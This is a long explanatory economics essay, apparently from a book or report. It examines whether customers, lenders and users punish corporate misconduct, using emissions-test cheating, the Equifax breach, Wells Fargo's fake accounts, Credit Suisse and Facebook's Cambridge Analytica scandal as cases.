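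That result is so large that it is hard to believe. In competitive markets, a violation was associated with sales growth about 17 percentage points lower, on top of the small effect seen in other markets. But firms without violations in competitive markets were growing 18 points faster than similar firms elsewhere, so the offenders were growing at a fairly ordinary rate. The gap looks more like a difference between young and established companies than like customers punishing misconduct.

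There is better evidence that firms facing competitive threats take more care. These firms had fewer workplace injuries, spent more on what Chen and colleagues interpret as safety, and were more likely to tie executives' pay to social and environmental targets. Competition was associated with less harmful behaviour but had no detectable effect on good works, as one would expect if these firms were mainly trying to avoid trouble.

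Fraud shows a similar pattern. Boone's *Product Differentiation Benchmarking and Corporate Fraud* reports that when a firm's products are one standard deviation more similar to other firms' products, its rate of fraud cases is 14.8–23.7% lower. Customers can switch more easily when rivals sell similar products, but investors can also compare the firm's accounts with those of its rivals, so the lower rate could reflect a greater risk of being found out.

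### When customers want the wrongdoing

In the cases so far, customers disliked the misconduct or at least did not benefit from it. Drivers in New York State, however, must have their cars' emissions tested at a private garage, and they want to pass. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million of these tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010.

The state fixed the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations couldn't compete on price. Most also repaired cars, and repairs were worth far more to them than the test. A driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to come back the following year.

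Each additional rival within 0.2 miles of a station raised its pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. That is small, but only 7% of cars failed, so each rival turned roughly one failure in 80 into a pass. The first rival had about three times this effect. Bennett and colleagues estimate that about 39,000 of the cars that passed over the four years would have failed if no station had had a rival within 0.2 miles.

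The pattern of pass rates fits cheating well, although higher pass rates alone don't prove it, since stations in busy areas might see cleaner cars. Stations that tested only their own organization's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, didn't become more lenient when other stations were nearby. Competition also didn't help the owners of luxury cars, who were less likely to switch stations. New stations, which badly needed customers, responded more strongly to nearby rivals than established ones did.

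The most convincing evidence comes from a difference in the rules for older and newer cars. A mechanic can erase the fault codes stored in a car's computer, but this also resets the computer's self-checks, and a car with too many unfinished checks can't pass the emissions test. Cars from 1996 to 2000 were allowed two unfinished checks and newer cars only one, so the older cars were easier to pass dishonestly. An extra rival was associated with a pass rate about 0.25 percentage points higher for the older cars and almost no change for the newer ones. Bennett and colleagues caution that the result isn't definitively causal, because rivals aren't randomly located.

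In the honesty condition, φ is negative for such a station because it gains customers by cheating and loses them by being honest. Future profit therefore gives it a reason to cheat, which is stronger when its regular customers are more profitable. Only something outside the market can restrain it, such as the state, which revoked 66 stations' licences in 2010 and suspended another 109.

The same problem can arise wherever customers pay a firm to judge them. Companies that issue bonds pay for their own credit ratings, and they prefer high ones. Bennett and colleagues cite research by Becker and Milbourn, who found that ratings rose after a third agency entered the market.

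### Which misconduct can competition punish?

Competition lets customers punish misconduct when they find out about it, object to it, and can buy something similar elsewhere. Customers don't object to misconduct in emissions tests, so adding competitors makes it worse.

This can happen even if customers want only the low price that comes with the wrongdoing. Bennett and colleagues point to a study by Cai and Liu that links competition with tax avoidance among Chinese manufacturers. A firm that avoids tax can charge less, and its customers have no obvious reason to ask why its prices are low.

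Investors' reactions also depend on who was harmed. In the 30 days around the news of a violation against customers, Chen and colleagues found that shares fell by 1.5% more than expected at the firms facing the most competitive threat, and by an insignificant 0.3% at those facing the least. For violations against employees, the figures were 1.2% and 0.2%. Environmental violations produced no detectable fall at any level of competition, much like the British penalties for harm to outsiders. (Firms under more threat did commit fewer environmental violations, but lost business doesn't easily explain why.)

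Customers also have to know about misconduct to punish it, and a large corporate buyer is better placed to find out than an individual consumer. In *Do Major Corporate Customers Deter Supplier Misconduct?*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2025) found that suppliers' misconduct fell after they gained a major customer, and that major customers punished acute violations by ending the relationship.

But a firm that would lose customers over bad news also has more reason to hide it. Li and Zhan (2019), in *Product Market Threats and Stock Crash Risk*, found that firms facing more competitive threat were more prone to sudden collapses in their share price. They suggest that managers under pressure hold back bad news until there is too much to conceal, and it all comes out at once. Some firms in competitive markets may therefore appear well behaved only because their misconduct has not been discovered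 yet.

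## What happens when the people harmed are not the customers?

Third-party harm is harm to people who do no business with a firm and so have no business to withdraw. If a steelworks poisons a river, neighbours who never bought its steel can't punish it by buying less. Reputation protects such victims only if the firm's customers, lenders or staff act on the victims' behalf, or take the harm as a warning that the firm will treat them badly too.

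Credit bureaus are a good test because they hold data on nearly every American adult and sell most of it to others. A 2017 breach at Equifax, one of the three large American bureaus, exposed the data of about 147 million people.

### Who pays a credit bureau?

Equifax and its rivals, Experian and TransUnion, collect records of people's debts and payments, largely from lenders, and sell reports on those people to lenders, employers and landlords. Wieczner and Roberts (2017), in *The Equifax Breach Could End the Credit Industry as We Know It*, report that nearly two-thirds of Equifax's $3.1 billion revenue in 2016 came from selling data to banks, mortgage providers and marketers. Equifax also sells credit monitoring to the public, but the unit that does this brought in just under a tenth of revenue, according to Equifax's *2018 Annual Report*.

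Most people never chose to have a file at Equifax, and they can't take it elsewhere. As Wieczner and Roberts point out, someone who opts out of credit scores opts out of modern financial life. The nearest thing to exit is a credit freeze, which stops new lenders from seeing the file and so costs the bureau a sale. But people have to lift the freeze whenever they want to borrow, and in 2017 bureaus could typically charge $5–10 for one. (A federal law made freezes free a year later.)

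### The breach and the delay

GAO's *Data Protection* (2018), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes how the attackers got in. On 8 March 2017 a government team publicly identified a flaw in Apache Struts, a widely available tool for building web applications. Equifax circulated the warning to an out-of-date mailing list, so it never reached the people who should have fixed the flaw. A scan a week later also failed to detect the flaw.

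On 13 May attackers used the flaw to enter the website where people dispute errors in their credit reports. They found unencrypted passwords that opened another 48 databases and copied data for about 76 days. Equifax had a device for spotting suspicious traffic, but it had been letting encrypted traffic through uninspected because a digital certificate had expired months earlier.

Equifax discovered the breach on 29 July and told the public on 7 September, 40 days later. The stolen records included names, birth dates and Social Security numbers. Equifax spent part of the delay identifying whose data had been stolen. Even its largest federal customers received no earlier warning, because their contracts required Equifax to report only breaches of the systems that served them.

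### What the customers did

Within a week Equifax's shares had fallen by more than 32%, to $96.66, according to Reuters' *As Equifax Shares Tumble After Hacking, Wall Street Analysts Stay Bullish* (2017). That is over twenty times the average fall that Akey and colleagues found around data breaches. Equifax had about 121 million shares, so it had lost some $5.5 billion of its $17 billion market value.

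Customers also reacted. In Reuters' *Equifax Warns About Impact of Data Breach on its Business* (2017), executives said that businesses and government agencies were putting off signing contracts. But few seem to have left. CIO Dive (2018) reports that revenue in the last quarter of 2017 was 4.7% higher than a year earlier. By the first anniversary of the announcement, the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported, quarterly revenue had reached a record $877 million and the share price had recovered almost 90% of its fall. Equifax said there had been no mass defection of clients.

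The damage is easier to see in the unit that sells credit reports to American businesses. Its revenue fell 1% in 2018, to $1.2 billion, while the international and employment-records units grew by 7–8%. The American unit was growing at 8% a year by the last quarter of 2019, according to Equifax (2020).

Revenue has kept growing since then. Equifax (2026) reported $6.07 billion for 2025, nearly double the figure for the year before the breach. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue rose another 10% to $1.693 billion, and dpa-AFX's *Equifax Inc Profit Advances In Q3* (2026) gives a profit of $211.7 million. InTickers' *Equifax Inc. (EFX) Stock Analysis* put the share price at $182.36 in late October 2026, compared with about $142 before the breach. That is a modest return for nine years, but so much else happened in that time that it is weak evidence of the breach's effect.

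The best-known customer to leave Equifax was the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, which suspended a $7.25 million contract in October 2017. GAO's account makes the suspension look much less like a punishment. Experian had underbid Equifax for the work before anyone discovered the breach. Equifax protested, and three weeks after the breach became public, the IRS gave it this short-term contract to keep a "critical" service running while GAO considered the protest. GAO rejected the protest days after the suspension, and Experian took over.

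Federal agencies mostly used voice instead, pressing Equifax to make changes. Three of them inspected its data centre and told it to fix a number of minor technical problems. The IRS kept a separate contract for credit reports but cut the deadline for reporting a breach from 24 hours to one, and the Social Security Administration also rewrote its contract to require prompt notice. Few of the people whose data Equifax held could have inspected the data centre themselves.

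### Why lenders stayed

The attackers copied Equifax's files but did not damage them, so a report on a loan applicant was as useful to a bank in October 2017 as it had been in April.

A bank also couldn't replace that report exactly. Lenders choose which bureaus to report to, if any, so the three files on one person overlap but aren't identical. Suppose an applicant has stopped paying a car loan that appears only in the Equifax file. A bank that has dropped Equifax on principle will lend to this person, while its competitors will not. The bank would bear the cost of its protest, and the benefit would go mostly to strangers.

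Mortgage lenders had even less choice. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy a large share of American mortgages, generally required a credit report that merged the files of all three bureaus. A lender that wanted to sell them its loans had to keep buying from Equifax, however angry it was, because files from the other two bureaus alone would not meet the requirement.

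### What did Equifax pay, and to whom?

In July 2019 Equifax agreed to a large settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and most states, worth at least $575 million and up to $700 million. Victims could claim for documented losses and sign up for free credit monitoring. Those who already had monitoring could ask for $125 in cash instead, but the settlement set aside only $31 million for these payments, enough to pay 248,000 people in full. So many applied that the FTC warned them to expect far less than $125.

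In September 2018 the Los Angeles Times expected Equifax to make a record profit in 2019. The company instead lost $398.8 million that year, mainly because of legal costs from the breach. Shareholders had also sued, alleging that Equifax had made false statements about its data security, according to a summary by the law firm BLB&G.

Repair was the larger expense. Equifax planned to spend an extra $1.25 billion on technology and security between 2018 and 2020, and Equifax (2026) puts the cost of the whole programme at $3 billion. The table separates these costs from the business that Equifax lost. The last row is a rough estimate, assuming that sales to American businesses would otherwise have grown by 5% in 2018 and that the shortfall lasted two years.

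| Cost | Amount | Kind of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation, credit monitoring and professional fees in 2017, after insurance | $114 million | Repair and legal |
| Settlement of 2019 | $575–700 million | Legal |
| Extra technology and security spending, 2018–2020 | $1.25 billion | Repair |
| Lost sales to American businesses, 2018–2019 | About $140 million | Reputation |

On this estimate, the lost sales were worth less than 1% of the company's value before the breach, so the leaving share (φ) was below 0.01 even if every dollar of those sales would have been profit.

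The loss looks larger when measured by share price. American shares rose by about a sixth in the year after the breach, so a 90% recovery still left Equifax worth roughly $3.4 billion less than if it had kept pace. Subtracting $700 million for the settlement leaves $2.7 billion, which the usual method would count as reputational loss. But $1.25 billion of that matches the extra spending on technology and security. The remaining amount, roughly $1.5 billion, is about 9% of the company's earlier value, and it also reflects a year of other news, such as changes in how many mortgages Americans were taking out.

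At the lower figure, fear of losing customers could not have justified anything like $1.25 billion of precautions, even if the managers had known that a breach was coming. At the higher one, it might just have done so. (Some of the money also bought modern systems that Equifax now credits with helping it launch new products, so the true price of adequate security was lower.)

Equifax had commercial reasons for its repair spending, as well as pressure from courts and regulators. The company told shareholders that it was working to regain its customers' trust, and customers had reason to worry about a supplier that couldn't keep data safe. Eight state banking regulators had also ordered it to tighten its oversight. We can't tell from the spending totals how much each kind of pressure mattered.

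Equifax's managers faced personal consequences regardless of what its customers did. Richard Smith was no longer chief executive when he testified to Congress in October 2017, and the company later hired new heads of security and technology and added four directors. The prospect of losing a job can deter a manager even when the firm would keep its customers.

Wieczner and Roberts suggested that Equifax might profit from the breach, because it was offering victims a year of free credit monitoring. If one in ten then paid to continue, its annual revenue would double. That would have made φ negative in the honesty condition. Instead, revenue in the consumer unit fell by 8% in 2018. This wasn't purely a boycott, because Equifax had stopped advertising to American consumers for over a year.

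### How Equifax treated complaints afterwards

People who can't leave a credit bureau can still dispute what is in their file, and Equifax processes about 765,000 disputes a month. CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025) found flaws in how Equifax had handled disputes since at least October 2017, the month after it announced the breach. Equifax accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

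When someone disputed a debt, Equifax usually passed the dispute to the company that had reported the debt. It sent only one or two numeric codes, a little text and any documents it had accepted. In the vast majority of cases, Equifax then adopted that company's answer without review, even if the consumer had sent contrary evidence. Its agents did not look at most of the documents people submitted online. If someone disputed the same item more than twice in 90 days, Equifax presumed the later disputes were frivolous unless they contained new information. Some people received letters stating both that an item was accurate and that Equifax had deleted it.

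The company on the other side of such a dispute is often a lender, and lenders pay Equifax. Checking the lenders' answers properly would have cost Equifax money and annoyed these customers, for the benefit of people who couldn't leave. Equifax had promised in its 2018 report to become "consumer-friendly" and to spend over $50 million on websites and service centres for the public, about 4% of the extra sum it planned for technology and security.

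The order also covers an error that affected customers directly. In 2022, faulty code caused Equifax to sell lenders wrong credit scores. More than 600,000 people had scores that were at least 10 points too low, and some may have been offered worse loans as a result. Equifax corrected the code in 22 days, whereas the problems with disputes lasted for years. One would expect this difference if Equifax cared more about paying customers, but a coding error is also much easier to fix than a system for handling complaints.

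The CFPB fined Equifax $15 million, slightly less than one day's revenue. The order is good evidence that the 2017 scandal did not make Equifax careful with consumers in general. It is weaker evidence that consumers' inability to leave was the cause, because it includes no comparison with a similar firm whose customers are the people in its files.

### Fraud costs firms customers, but pollution rarely does

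Studies of many firms suggest that Equifax's case is fairly typical. Alexander (1999), in *On the Nature of the Reputational Penalty for Corporate Crime*, looked at federal crimes by listed American companies. Reports of customers ending or suspending their dealings, or of managers or employees leaving, were more common when the crime harmed customers, as in fraud, than when it harmed third parties, as in environmental crime. By this standard, the departures of Equifax's top executives were unusual.

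Share-price evidence is consistent with this. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that firms lost market value when news of a violation came out, but only about as much as they had to pay in legal penalties, and the loss was larger when the penalty was larger. Investors therefore seem to have expected firms to pay the penalties and keep their customers. By contrast, *Cost to firms of cooking the books* found that firms that falsified their accounts lost far more from damage to their reputation than from penalties.

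According to *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, a summary by the asset manager Mirova, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000 but had documented fines for only 148, so it is hard to rule out a small reputational loss. Still, more recent American violations show the same pattern, and Armour and colleagues' British result for harm to outsiders also fits it.

Customers' indifference to strangers may be only part of the explanation. A fraud shows that a firm is willing to lie, which matters to anyone who deals with it, while a chemical spill may show only that a valve was old. Investors may also have known for years that the firm polluted. What the breach at Equifax revealed could also explain why its shares fell so far at first. Most of the victims were third parties, but the breach showed that Equifax was careless with data, which its customers paid it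 to handle.

When customers don't react, most of the deterrence has to come from legal penalties, which may deter large firms less. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Lott, Karpoff and Rankine, 1999) found no significant relationship between the size of an environmental penalty and that of the firm. A $5 million penalty is 0.5% of the value of a $1 billion company and 0.005% of the value of a $100 billion one. Average penalties have risen in dollars since the 1980s and 1990s but fallen relative to the market value of the firms that pay them.

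## Why do depositors and lenders stay with a scandal-hit bank?

Wells Fargo, one of the four largest American banks, cheated its own customers. Unlike the people in Equifax's files, who weren't Equifax's customers and had no business to withdraw, most of them could have moved their money to another bank in the same town. Few left after they learned in 2016 what the bank had done.

### Sales quotas and unauthorized accounts

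Wells Fargo built its branch business on cross-selling, which means selling more products to existing customers. Managers gave each branch a quota for the number and type of products. They added any shortfall to the next day's target, according to *The Wells Fargo Cross-Selling Scandal* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019). Personal bankers could earn bonuses of up to 15–20% of their salary. But employees who broke the rules mostly blamed the pressure, not the bonuses, according to the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (Independent Directors of the Board of Wells Fargo, 2017). Many thought they would lose their jobs if they missed their targets.

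Thousands of Wells Fargo employees met their targets by cheating. The Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion* reports that the bank admitted in a 2020 settlement that, between 2002 and 2016, employees forged signatures, created PINs for debit cards that nobody had ordered, and moved customers' money into unauthorized accounts to make them look used. They also changed customers' contact details, which kept customers from learning about the accounts or receiving the bank's satisfaction surveys.

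The managers of the branch business knew about this as early as 2002. They could also see that customers were ignoring many new accounts. The share of new accounts that customers funded with more than a trivial sum fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. The managers blamed dishonest individuals, and the bank dismissed about 5,300 employees but kept the quotas.

The Los Angeles Times described the sales pressure in 2013, but the story became national news only in September 2016, when the bank agreed to pay $185 million to two federal regulators and the city of Los Angeles.

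### The mass departure that didn't happen

The following month the consulting firm cg42 surveyed 1,000 people who used Wells Fargo as their main bank. Shen (2016) reported in *Wells Fargo's Scandal Could End Up Costing Bank $8 Billion* that 14% said they had already decided to bank elsewhere. In cg42's worst case, the bank would lose $212 billion of deposits, or 17% of the total, within 18 months. Mortgage Professional America's *Wells Fargo's troubles may only get worse from here* gives a lower forecast of $99 billion. Only 3% of the customers surveyed said the scandal had affected them directly, but Consumerist's *Fake Account Fiasco Could Cost Wells Fargo $4B, Thousands Of Customers* (2016) reports that the share with a good opinion of the bank had fallen from 60% to 24%.

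Wells Fargo (2016) published its own figures for the same month.

| Retail banking, October 2016 | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|
| New checking accounts | −44% |
| Credit card applications | −50% |
| Checking accounts closed by customers | +3% |
| Customers actively using a checking account | +3.9% |
| Average consumer and small-business deposits | +8% |

(Some of the press misread the third row. Shen (2016), in *Wells Fargo Account Openings Have Tanked 44%*, took it to mean that the bank had lost 3% of its checking customers.)

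Customers did think less of Wells Fargo, and its customer loyalty score fell from 62.6% in August to 52.3% in October. But deposits kept growing. They averaged $1.305 trillion in 2017, 4% more than the year before, according to the bank's *Full Year 2017 Net Income of $22.2 Billion*. Revenue was flat at $88.4 billion, and profit rose slightly only because a new tax law added $3.35 billion.

The 44% fall in new accounts is the best evidence that the public punished Wells Fargo, but it overstates the punishment. The bank had abolished its sales goals in September and was advertising less, so it would have opened fewer accounts even if nobody had heard of the scandal. Some of the accounts it didn't open were presumably ones no customer would have wanted.

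Telling a pollster that you are leaving your bank is easier than leaving it. Bankrate quotes an analyst, Mark Schwanhausser, who said it takes "a ton of TNT" to get Americans to leave a bank, and cites a 2015 survey in which 60% of adults who had never switched expected it to be at least somewhat difficult. Some customers also liked the staff at their own branch, whatever they thought of head office. The 97% of customers who hadn't been affected directly would have had to go to the trouble of switching over something that had happened to other people.

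### Borrowers moved, but deposits did not

Yang (2025), in *Trust as an entry barrier*, studied whether the Wells Fargo scandal drove mortgage borrowers to fintech lenders, which are non-bank companies that handle the whole application online. Yang measured each county's exposure to the scandal by Wells Fargo's share of local bank deposits in 2015, then compared how lending changed in more and less exposed counties after the news broke. Fintech lenders were growing everywhere, so only extra growth in the more exposed counties would point to the scandal.

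The working-paper version, *Trust as an Entry Barrier* (Yang, 2021), reports that where Wells Fargo's share of deposits was one standard deviation (10.4 percentage points) higher, the chance that a borrower chose a fintech lender rose by an extra 0.12 percentage points, from an average of 7.6%. In Gallup surveys, the share of people who trusted banks fell by about three points, from an average of 29.6%. Borrowers also became slightly less likely to use banks other than Wells Fargo, so the scandal also hurt banks that weren't involved. Fintech lending didn't grow faster in counties where JPMorgan Chase had a large share, which suggests that the cause wasn't a general retreat from big banks.

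Deposits barely changed. A summary of the published article by UC Davis, where Yang teaches, suggests deposit insurance was probably the reason. Switching costs are another possible reason. Someone who needs a mortgage is already shopping and can choose another lender with hardly any extra effort, whereas a depositor has to move an account already in use. The county figures are consistent with both explanations.

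The effect on mortgages is also small, at about one borrower in 800 for each standard deviation, and loss of trust may not be the cause. *Trust in Traditional Finance and Consumer Fintech Adoption* (Okat, Paaso and Pursiainen, 2025) used two experiments and a survey of Dutch households, and found no consistent evidence that people who distrust banks are keener on fintech. But it looked at products such as cryptocurrencies and peer-to-peer loans, and mortgages may be different.

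Yang's results and Wells Fargo's own figures suggest that a scandal reduces a bank's new business more than its existing business. If that lasted, the bank could still shrink a lot. For example, if a bank normally loses and replaces a tenth of its customers each year, and a scandal cuts new customers by 44% without changing the rate at which customers leave, the bank shrinks by only 4.4% in the first year but eventually by 44%. This didn't happen at Wells Fargo, where, Bankrate reports, the number of active checking customers had grown for five quarters in a row by the end of 2018.

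Wells Fargo is only one bank, but Demerjian, Houston and colleagues (2026), in *Customer Capital and Deposit Stability*, studied 36,507 branches of 206 American banks between 2014 and 2020. They defined a reputation shock as a rise of at least 10 points in an index from the data company RepRisk, which scores each bank from 0 to 100 on bad publicity about its conduct. They also tested thresholds of 15, 20 and 25 points. They compared each branch's deposit growth in the year after a shock with its growth at other times, and with growth at other banks' branches in the same county and year.

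Deposits grew 0.4 to 1.5 percentage points more slowly after a shock, compared with an average growth rate of 10.8%. So a scandal-hit bank's deposits typically kept growing, but ended the year 0.4–1.3% lower than they would otherwise have been. If the bank never made up the difference, and profit moves in line with deposits, the leaving share (φ) would be between 0.004 and 0.013.

Demerjian and colleagues also found that customers were more forgiving where they liked their branch. Among branches of the same bank in the same county, those with better Google reviews kept more of their deposits. A rating one standard deviation higher offset about a third of the loss after a shock of 10 points or more. The estimated protection is slightly larger for frauds than for other scandals, but less precise, so it is too early to say whether a well-liked branch gives less protection after a fraud, as they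 conclude.

Depositors do move their money for other reasons. *Depositor Characteristics and Deposit Stability* (Narayanan and Ratnadiwakara, 2024) used mobile-phone locations to work out who visits which bank. When market interest rates rose in 2022 and 2023, banks with more financially sophisticated customers lost more deposits, even though they had raised the rates they paid. A few people also move their money on principle. The Tax Justice Network describes preliminary research in which savings banks gained deposits in counties with more banks linked to the Dakota Access oil pipeline.

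### The Federal Reserve's asset cap

In February 2018 the Federal Reserve, which supervises large American banks, barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its total assets at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion, until it improved its governance and risk controls (Federal Reserve, *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo*, 2018). The bank also agreed to replace four directors that year.

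Wells Fargo could still take deposits and make loans, but each deposit added cash, which counts as an asset. Once at its asset limit, the bank could accept a deposit only by reducing its other assets by the same amount. It planned to make room for ordinary customers by cutting corporate deposits and trading assets, according to the Oman Observer's *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over scandal* (2018). After that, flat deposits didn't show whether customers wanted to leave, because the bank was turning some away.

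Wells Fargo's executives expected to satisfy the Federal Reserve by the end of 2018, but it took them more than seven years. InvestmentNews' *Fed ends Wells Fargo's asset cap restriction, opening long-blocked path to growth* (2025) reports that the regulator rejected the bank's plans several times and that the chief executive, Tim Sloan, stepped down in 2019. Meanwhile, the other large American banks increased their assets by 18.5% to 141.8%, according to *Wells Fargo's seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead*. McNamee, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Wells Fargo might have added $400 billion in deposits between 2019 and 2024 if it had kept up with national growth.

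The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted Wells Fargo's asset cap in June 2025. Wells Fargo (2026) reports average deposits of $1.339 trillion for the first quarter of that year, less than 3% above the 2017 figure. By the third quarter of 2026 they had reached $1.483 trillion, up 11% in a year, according to 金融界's *富国银行第三季度营收218.70亿美元同比增2%，净利润59.51亿美元同比增6%* (2026). The bank therefore added about four times as much in a year and a half as it had in the previous seven years, which makes it hard to argue that its reputation had kept deposits flat.

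In March 2026 the Federal Reserve ended what remained of its 2018 order against Wells Fargo. It was the bank's last public consent order, a formal agreement to fix problems a regulator has found. The bank had been under at least one such order for 15 years, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years* (2026).

The cap seems to have penalized the bank in a way its customers had not. InvestmentNews cites one estimate that it cost the bank about $39 billion in profit. If that loss was spread evenly over seven years, it was worth about $26 billion at the start, using a discount factor of 0.9. If the bank would otherwise have kept earning its 2017 profit of $22.2 billion a year, the cap took 13% of its future profit, equivalent to a leaving share of 0.13. That is at least ten times what Demerjian and colleagues' results imply for an ordinary scandal.

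The true cost may have been much lower. In 2018 the bank expected to lose only $300–400 million in the first year, and at that rate the same calculation gives less than 1%. The cap's effect also varied from year to year. In late 2023, Sloan's successor Charlie Scharf said in Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo CEO Says Fed Asset Cap Will Cause Pain, Eventually* that it was not then a material limitation, because of where deposits and loan demand were heading.

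Even at the higher figure, the cap differed from losing customers as a deterrent. It was the first penalty of its kind, as Schroeder (2026) notes, so the managers who kept the quotas going before 2016 had no reason to fear it, though managers at other banks now do. It lasted until the bank had improved its controls, whereas angry customers may come back as soon as they forget. It also hurt some of the bank's borrowers, and it is difficult to punish a bank this way when many people need it to lend. In April 2020 Wells Fargo said the cap was limiting how many applications it could take for emergency pandemic loans to small businesses. The Federal Reserve loosened the cap within days, according to Dodd Frank Update's *Fed allows Wells to expand lending past cap limits* (2020).

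### Deposit insurance and the implicit guarantee

Depositors and lenders can lose money if a bank fails, so they would normally pay attention to how it behaves. Two kinds of protection weaken this incentive.

American deposit insurance explicitly promises to repay up to $250,000 per depositor at each insured bank if the bank fails. A family with $20,000 in a checking account therefore doesn't need to work out whether a scandal will cause the bank to fail. The family may still have reasons to leave, since insurance doesn't refund fees on an account that nobody asked for, but those reasons aren't urgent.

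Bondholders and other large lenders have no such insurance, but if the bank is big enough, they may count on an implicit guarantee. Suppose investors think a bank has a 1% chance of failing in the next year, and that they would lose 60% of their money if it did. They will want about 0.6 percentage points of extra interest. If a scandal raises the chance of failure to 2%, they will want about 1.2 points. On $100 billion of bonds, the scandal eventually costs the bank another $600 million a year.

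Now suppose lenders believe that, if the bank failed, the government would rescue them four times out of five. The same scandal then raises the interest rate they demand by only 0.12 percentage points, or $120 million a year. The expected rescue makes borrowing cheaper for the bank and removes four-fifths of the extra interest lenders would have charged for its misconduct.

Researchers estimate the value of this guarantee by comparing what large and small banks pay to borrow, after allowing for differences in risk. *The End of Market Discipline?* (Acharya, Anginer and Warburton, 2016) estimates that large American institutions borrowed at rates about 0.3 percentage points lower on average between 1990 and 2012, with the gap peaking at more than one point in 2009. The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of April 2014 estimated that in 2012 the guarantee was still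 worth up to $70 billion to the most important American banks and up to $300 billion to those in the euro area.

After the 2008 crisis, governments made large banks hold more capital and plan for their failure. They also gave regulators powers to impose losses on bondholders. Large banks' borrowing advantage then shrank, at least in the United States. In *Large Bank Holding Companies* (2014), GAO used 42 statistical models to compare the borrowing costs of large and small banks. In all 42, large banks borrowed more cheaply in 2008 and 2009, but for 2011 to 2013 more than half of the models showed them paying more than small ones. *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, by Berndt, Duffie and Zhu, also finds that creditors of the largest American banks now expect a rescue much less than they did before 2008.

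But the guarantee may matter again in a crisis. When GAO reran its models with credit risk set as high as in the financial crisis, the results suggested that large banks might again have had a funding advantage. A guarantee against disaster is worth little in a calm year, so a small estimated advantage in such a year doesn't prove that investors have stopped believing in the guarantee.

### Why clients abandoned Credit Suisse

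Importance alone does not keep a bank's clients loyal. Credit Suisse lost clients even though it was on the international regulators' list of about 30 banks whose failure would endanger the world's financial system.

For a long time, clients stayed with Credit Suisse despite its scandals. In 2021 the bank lost about $5.5 billion when Archegos, an investment firm it had lent to, collapsed. It also had to freeze $10 billion of funds that it had sold to clients as safe, and one of its subsidiaries pleaded guilty in a fraud case over loans to Mozambique. Clients still brought in about 31 billion Swiss francs more than they took out that year.

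In October 2022, rumours spread on social media that Credit Suisse was about to fail. Customer deposits fell by more than half in six months, from 371 billion francs at the end of September to 233 billion at the end of December and 166 billion at the end of March 2023. On 19 March, the Swiss authorities arranged for its rival UBS to buy the bank for 3 billion francs, with help from the government and the central bank.

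Credit Suisse's clients stood to lose more than Wells Fargo's. Many were rich people and companies with far more than the 100,000 francs that Swiss deposit insurance covers. Someone with 5 million francs in the bank who sees a 2% chance of losing a fifth of it faces an expected loss of 20,000 francs, which is enough to justify the effort of moving the money. Rich clients often already have an account at another private bank, so they can move money easily.

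*Bank Branch Density and Bank Runs* finds that American banks with few branches, which had used digital banking to attract large uninsured deposits, lost more of those deposits in the 2023 crisis.

The scandals also had different implications for the banks' survival. Wells Fargo was earning over $20 billion a year when its customers learned about the accounts, and nobody seriously thought it would fail. Credit Suisse lost 7.3 billion francs in 2022, and its scandals had contributed to doubts about whether it could ever make money again. Its clients had put up with misconduct for years and left when they feared for their own money. Once enough of them were leaving, the rest had good reason to follow, however they felt about the bank's conduct, because a bank can't repay everyone at once.

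An implicit guarantee didn't stop depositors and lenders from leaving Credit Suisse, even though the Swiss state did step in. Depositors who stayed lost nothing, and ordinary bondholders kept their claims, which passed to UBS. But the authorities wiped out about 16 billion francs of the bank's riskiest bonds while its shareholders still received something, so some lenders who had correctly expected a rescue lost their entire investment.

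## Can users punish a platform that everyone else still uses?

Someone who deletes a Facebook account loses contact with everyone they know only through Facebook, whereas someone who closes a Wells Fargo account can still send money to friends who bank there. A Facebook account is free and takes minutes to delete, so leaving is hard mostly because of the lost contacts. A scandal in 2018 nevertheless gave users a strong reason to leave.

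### Facebook after Cambridge Analytica

In March 2018 the New York Times and the Observer reported that Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that had worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their permission. About 270,000 people had installed a personality quiz created by the academic Aleksandr Kogan. At the time, Facebook let apps collect data on their users' friends too, so the data covered as many as 87 million people. Facebook had known since 2015 that Kogan had passed data on, but it didn't tell the people affected.

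Calls to delete Facebook spread quickly, and Brian Acton, who had sold WhatsApp to Facebook four years earlier, joined in. When the Pew Research Center surveyed American users that May and June, 26% said they had deleted the app from their phones in the past year, and 42% said they had taken a break of several weeks or more. But people who delete the app still have an account, and people who take a break usually come back. Facebook's quarterly reports show little sign that users left.

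| Region | Daily users, end of 2017 | Daily users, mid-2018 | Daily users, end of 2018 | Revenue per user, last quarter of 2017 | Revenue per user, last quarter of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Canada | 184 million | 185 million | 186 million | $26.76 | $34.86 |
| Europe | 277 million | 279 million | 282 million | $8.86 | $10.98 |
| Asia-Pacific | 499 million | 546 million | 577 million | $2.54 | $2.96 |
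| Rest of the world | 441 million | 461 million | 478 million | $1.86 | $2.11 |

Users came closest to leaving Facebook in Europe, where daily users fell from 282 million in the first quarter of 2018 to 278 million in the third, then recovered. Facebook blamed a new EU privacy law. Its worldwide revenue rose 37% that year, to $55.8 billion.

Facebook's shares fell 18% in the seven trading days after the news but recovered the full loss by 10 May. In July they fell 19% in one day after the company forecast slower growth and higher spending, partly on security. Some of the penalty may therefore have come late, through repair costs, as it did at Equifax.

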